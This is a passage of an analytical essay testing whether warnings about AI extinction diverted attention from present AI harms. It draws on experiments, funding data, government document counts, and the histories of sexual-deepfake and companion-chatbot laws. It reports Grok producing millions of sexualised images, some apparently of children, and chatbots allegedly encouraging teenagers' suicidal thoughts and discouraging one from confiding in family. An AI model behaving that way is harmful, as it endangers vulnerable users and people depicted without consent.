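Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. People who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim depends on how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks, which the table shows.

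| Rating of immediate risks | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

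Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. With that many hypotheses, a few will look true by chance. The +0.18 effect runs against the distraction claim, because reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause ordinary harms.

The −0.42 result is the best evidence for distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. But only the second experiment had British participants, so the third can't rule out a small effect in Britain. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring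 at the expense of alertness to present problems".

In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not take the scenario literally, or a ten-point scale leaves too little room above "very serious".

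The experiment's limits matter more for governments than for voters. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through that coverage, so any distraction it caused in 2023 would already have affected everyone in the experiment. Participants could also rate every risk higher without rating any other lower, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten sessions a year has to take time from one risk to spend more on another.

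These experiments, like those on the phrase "killer robots", measured people's opinions, not how regulators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, says the result is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

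### Which messages make people act

In a second study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

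Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The wording mattered less than the theme, except in mental health, where one message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average.

This method shows only relative preferences, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Saying that a message would make you sign a petition is also much easier than signing one. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely thought of losing one to AI as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

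The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They want stronger rules on AI, including rules against the most extreme risks, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to create demand for such rules. As campaigners, they have an interest in showing that campaigns can work. But they also say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they would not obviously have wanted to find that these warnings persuade few other people.

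If they are right, the extinction image influenced the public less than both its supporters and its critics thought, so it is less likely to have crowded out other worries. It may still have influenced officials, who can put an issue on the agenda without public pressure.

### Where the money went

Grants are closer to what Buolamwini complained about. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

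These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for the best-known critics, but they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some of the grants were probably under discussion before the spring. The argument over extinction may even have helped these critics by making foundations feel they had to take a position on AI.

Google searches showed a similar pattern. People searched more for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" after the warnings of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. General interest in AI was rising throughout, so the warnings may not have caused the increases, and may have made them smaller.

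In 2025 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, praised Hoes and Gilardi's paper and wrote that he had been wrong to think attention to one AI risk distracts from others. He considered the effect on individual opinions and on the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the evidence supported neither. His main example was Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered both catastrophic risks and discrimination.

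### What government documents cover

If concern about extinction had pushed other harms off official agendas, government documents might show it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has sorted more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents by the risks they address, using an archive kept by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest.

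The MIT AI Risk Initiative found the widest coverage for the security of AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. Its *AI Governance Map* warns, however, that the model did not understand "governance failure" well enough for that result to be usable. The initiative found the least coverage for the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm. Most of the documents are American, so these rankings don't represent coverage worldwide.

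*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 684 federal documents dating from January 2020 to January 2026. The model scored each document on 24 risks: 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it clearly described measures, usually in at least a paragraph. The table gives the results for some of the risks.

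| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance, including emotional dependence | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
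| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 0 |

The category closest to the extinction image, AI pursuing its own goals, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination does. Dangerous capabilities appear more often, but that category includes help with weapons and hacking, which worry people who don't fear rogue machines. The two most common subjects, security and reliability, have no famous image. Officials seem to write most about problems for which they already have tools. A department with rules on computer security can easily extend them to AI, but there is no standard procedure for dealing with the devaluation of human work.

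These totals are only weak evidence against displacement, because they combine six years and three administrations. A better test would compare the share of new documents that mention discrimination before and after the spring of 2023. Even then, the effect of the 2025 change of president would be hard to separate from other influences.

Counting mentions also doesn't measure enforcement. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and each document counts equally, so a bill that died in committee can score as highly as a law that imposes fines. The archive also leaves out most general laws. The civil-rights rule from *Griggs* doesn't count because it doesn't mention AI, although courts can apply it to a hiring algorithm. Hung and colleagues make the same point about finance and health care, where their documents contain little about AI but older rules are strict.

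In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), Covi Franklin scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for silence to 3 for specific rules with some means of enforcing them. When he grouped the risks into eight broad areas, 58 per cent of the document-area pairs were scored as silence, 30 per cent as a bare mention, 10 per cent as specific provisions and 2 per cent as provisions with enforcement. Almost all of that 2 per cent came from the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

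Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67 on this scale and economic ones 0.30. This gap is only weak support for the critics, because Franklin chose the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, so they were bound to cover frontier risks more. The scores are also one person's judgement, though he published his reasons. His figures are better evidence that hardly any AI risk, vivid or dull, is covered by enforceable rules.

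### Sexual deepfakes

Two harms fell outside the three main images but eventually got their own laws, so they offer another test. The first is the sexual deepfake, a realistic fake picture or video that shows a real person naked or having sex. In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace, which sold tools for detecting fakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. It found that 96 per cent were non-consensual pornography, and that the pornographic videos it examined on specialist sites showed only women.

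Politicians that year talked mostly about elections. In May a video of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, spread online after someone slowed it down to make her sound drunk. The video was not a deepfake, but three weeks later the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, and its chairman warned of "nightmarish scenarios" for the 2020 presidential election. One witness, the law professor Danielle Citron, told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies had put her face into a pornographic video. In December Congress ordered intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, but it passed nothing to help women like Ayyub.

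State laws suggest that attention to election deepfakes did not stop legislators from acting on sexual ones. Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes from July 2019, two months before Texas's ban on election deepfakes took effect. That October, California's governor signed a law on each subject on the same day. State legislators who had seen the same Pelosi video as Congress could evidently deal with both. Congress did not pass a general law on election deepfakes either, so the attention supposedly diverted to them produced little federal legislation.

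Congress had other reasons to hesitate. States handled most criminal law on intimate images, and a federal statute known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2022 Congress let people sue over leaked intimate photographs, but the law did not clearly cover fakes.

The public then began to associate sexual deepfakes with particular victims. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and her friends and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother tried for months to have them removed, and succeeded after the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. In January 2024 sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post was viewed more than 45 million times before it was removed. Within a week senators introduced a bill to let victims sue. The Senate passed it that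 July, but the House did not take it up.

Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or fake. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Digital rights groups objected that people could abuse this rule to get lawful material taken down, since the act has no penalty for false requests.

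The next scandal started at the end of December 2025, when users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited help. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, and the act's penalties apply more clearly to people who publish images than to companies whose software makes them. A picture of a woman in a bikini is also not necessarily an "intimate" image under the act.

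Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and ministers brought into force a law, already passed by Parliament, that made creating such images an offence. The US Senate again passed its bill to let victims sue. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

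The EU added a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images to the same 2026 amendments that postponed its rules on hiring software. The images from the Grok scandal explain the ban but not the postponement, although the two changes together look like a vivid harm displacing a duller one. The European Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, before the scandal began, mainly because technical standards were late and companies had complained about costs.

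### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a program designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Officials knew about its risks before the public had an image of it in mind. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered one such app, Replika, to stop using Italians' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally fragile people.

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The pause letter became world news the next day. This is the most likely case of one AI risk taking attention from another, since a real death attributed to a chatbot competed for coverage with the hypothetical death of everyone. Still, the international press did pick up the Belgian report, and a Belgian minister called for clearer responsibility for such systems. The story might have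 faded even without the letter, because the man was an adult, his family kept his name private, and few people had used the app.

The American cases involved teenagers whose names and photographs were public and whose parents were willing to testify. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from Game of Thrones. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

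These lawsuits don't establish how much the chatbots contributed. Suicide usually has several causes, and the companies settled or contested the claims before any jury could weigh them. Character.AI and Google, its business partner, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only with the stories of suicide in late August 2025. They attribute this to the availability heuristic and to people's tendency to remember what they can relate to themselves. Most parents can imagine losing a child, but hardly anyone can picture a machine taking over the world except from films. The searches also suggest that one image can draw attention to AI rules in general instead of taking it from other risks.

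California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it. Governor Newsom signed it that October. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must say that it is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and have safeguards against producing sexually explicit pictures. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

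The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, not by how the company advertises it, so it may cover ChatGPT, which Raine had first used for schoolwork. The children's group Common Sense Media withdrew its support after late amendments weakened the bill. Newsom signed it and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that he said might amount to a ban. The stricter bill would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things.

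New York's requirements for suicide procedures and regular reminders took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026. The image also had influence in Washington, DC. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, the proposal for Congress to override those laws made an exception for child safety but not for laws on algorithmic discrimination.

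### Displaced, or waiting for a face?

Neither harm lost official attention after another harm gained it, as displacement would require. Sexual deepfakes had almost no federal attention to lose in 2019, and companion chatbots had little in 2023, when few legislators had heard of them. Both later got, fairly quickly, a named victim, a culprit and a short chain of events between them, as Keck and Sikkink would have predicted. Cruz introduced his bill eight months after Berry's classmate made the pictures, and Padilla introduced his three months after Garcia sued.

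The delay before that may have been partly due to technology. Making a convincing deepfake took some skill in 2019, but by 2023 a schoolboy could do it with an app. Companion chatbots weren't fluent enough to hold a teenager's attention for months until the early 2020s. More victims meant more stories, so the image of the danger grew along with the number of people harmed, and it is hard to say whether legislators were responding to the image or the harm.

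California is the most direct comparison because the same legislature and governor dealt with almost all of these risks at once. Between 29 September and 13 October 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 on catastrophic risk, SB 243 on companion chatbots and a law strengthening penalties for sexual deepfakes, and the state's rules on discrimination by hiring software came into force. A state with 120 legislators and a large staff can evidently work on several AI risks at the same time, though smaller bodies may not be able to.

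The harms that still lack rules are mostly those that no single company inflicts on an identifiable person. Environmental harm appeared in 38 of the federal documents but got specific measures in only two, although angry neighbours of data centres can describe the noise and the bills. In November 2026 such neighbours won nearly all of the roughly 40 local ballot measures on data centres, so the issue now has a vivid image and a political venue, though so far mostly at the town level.
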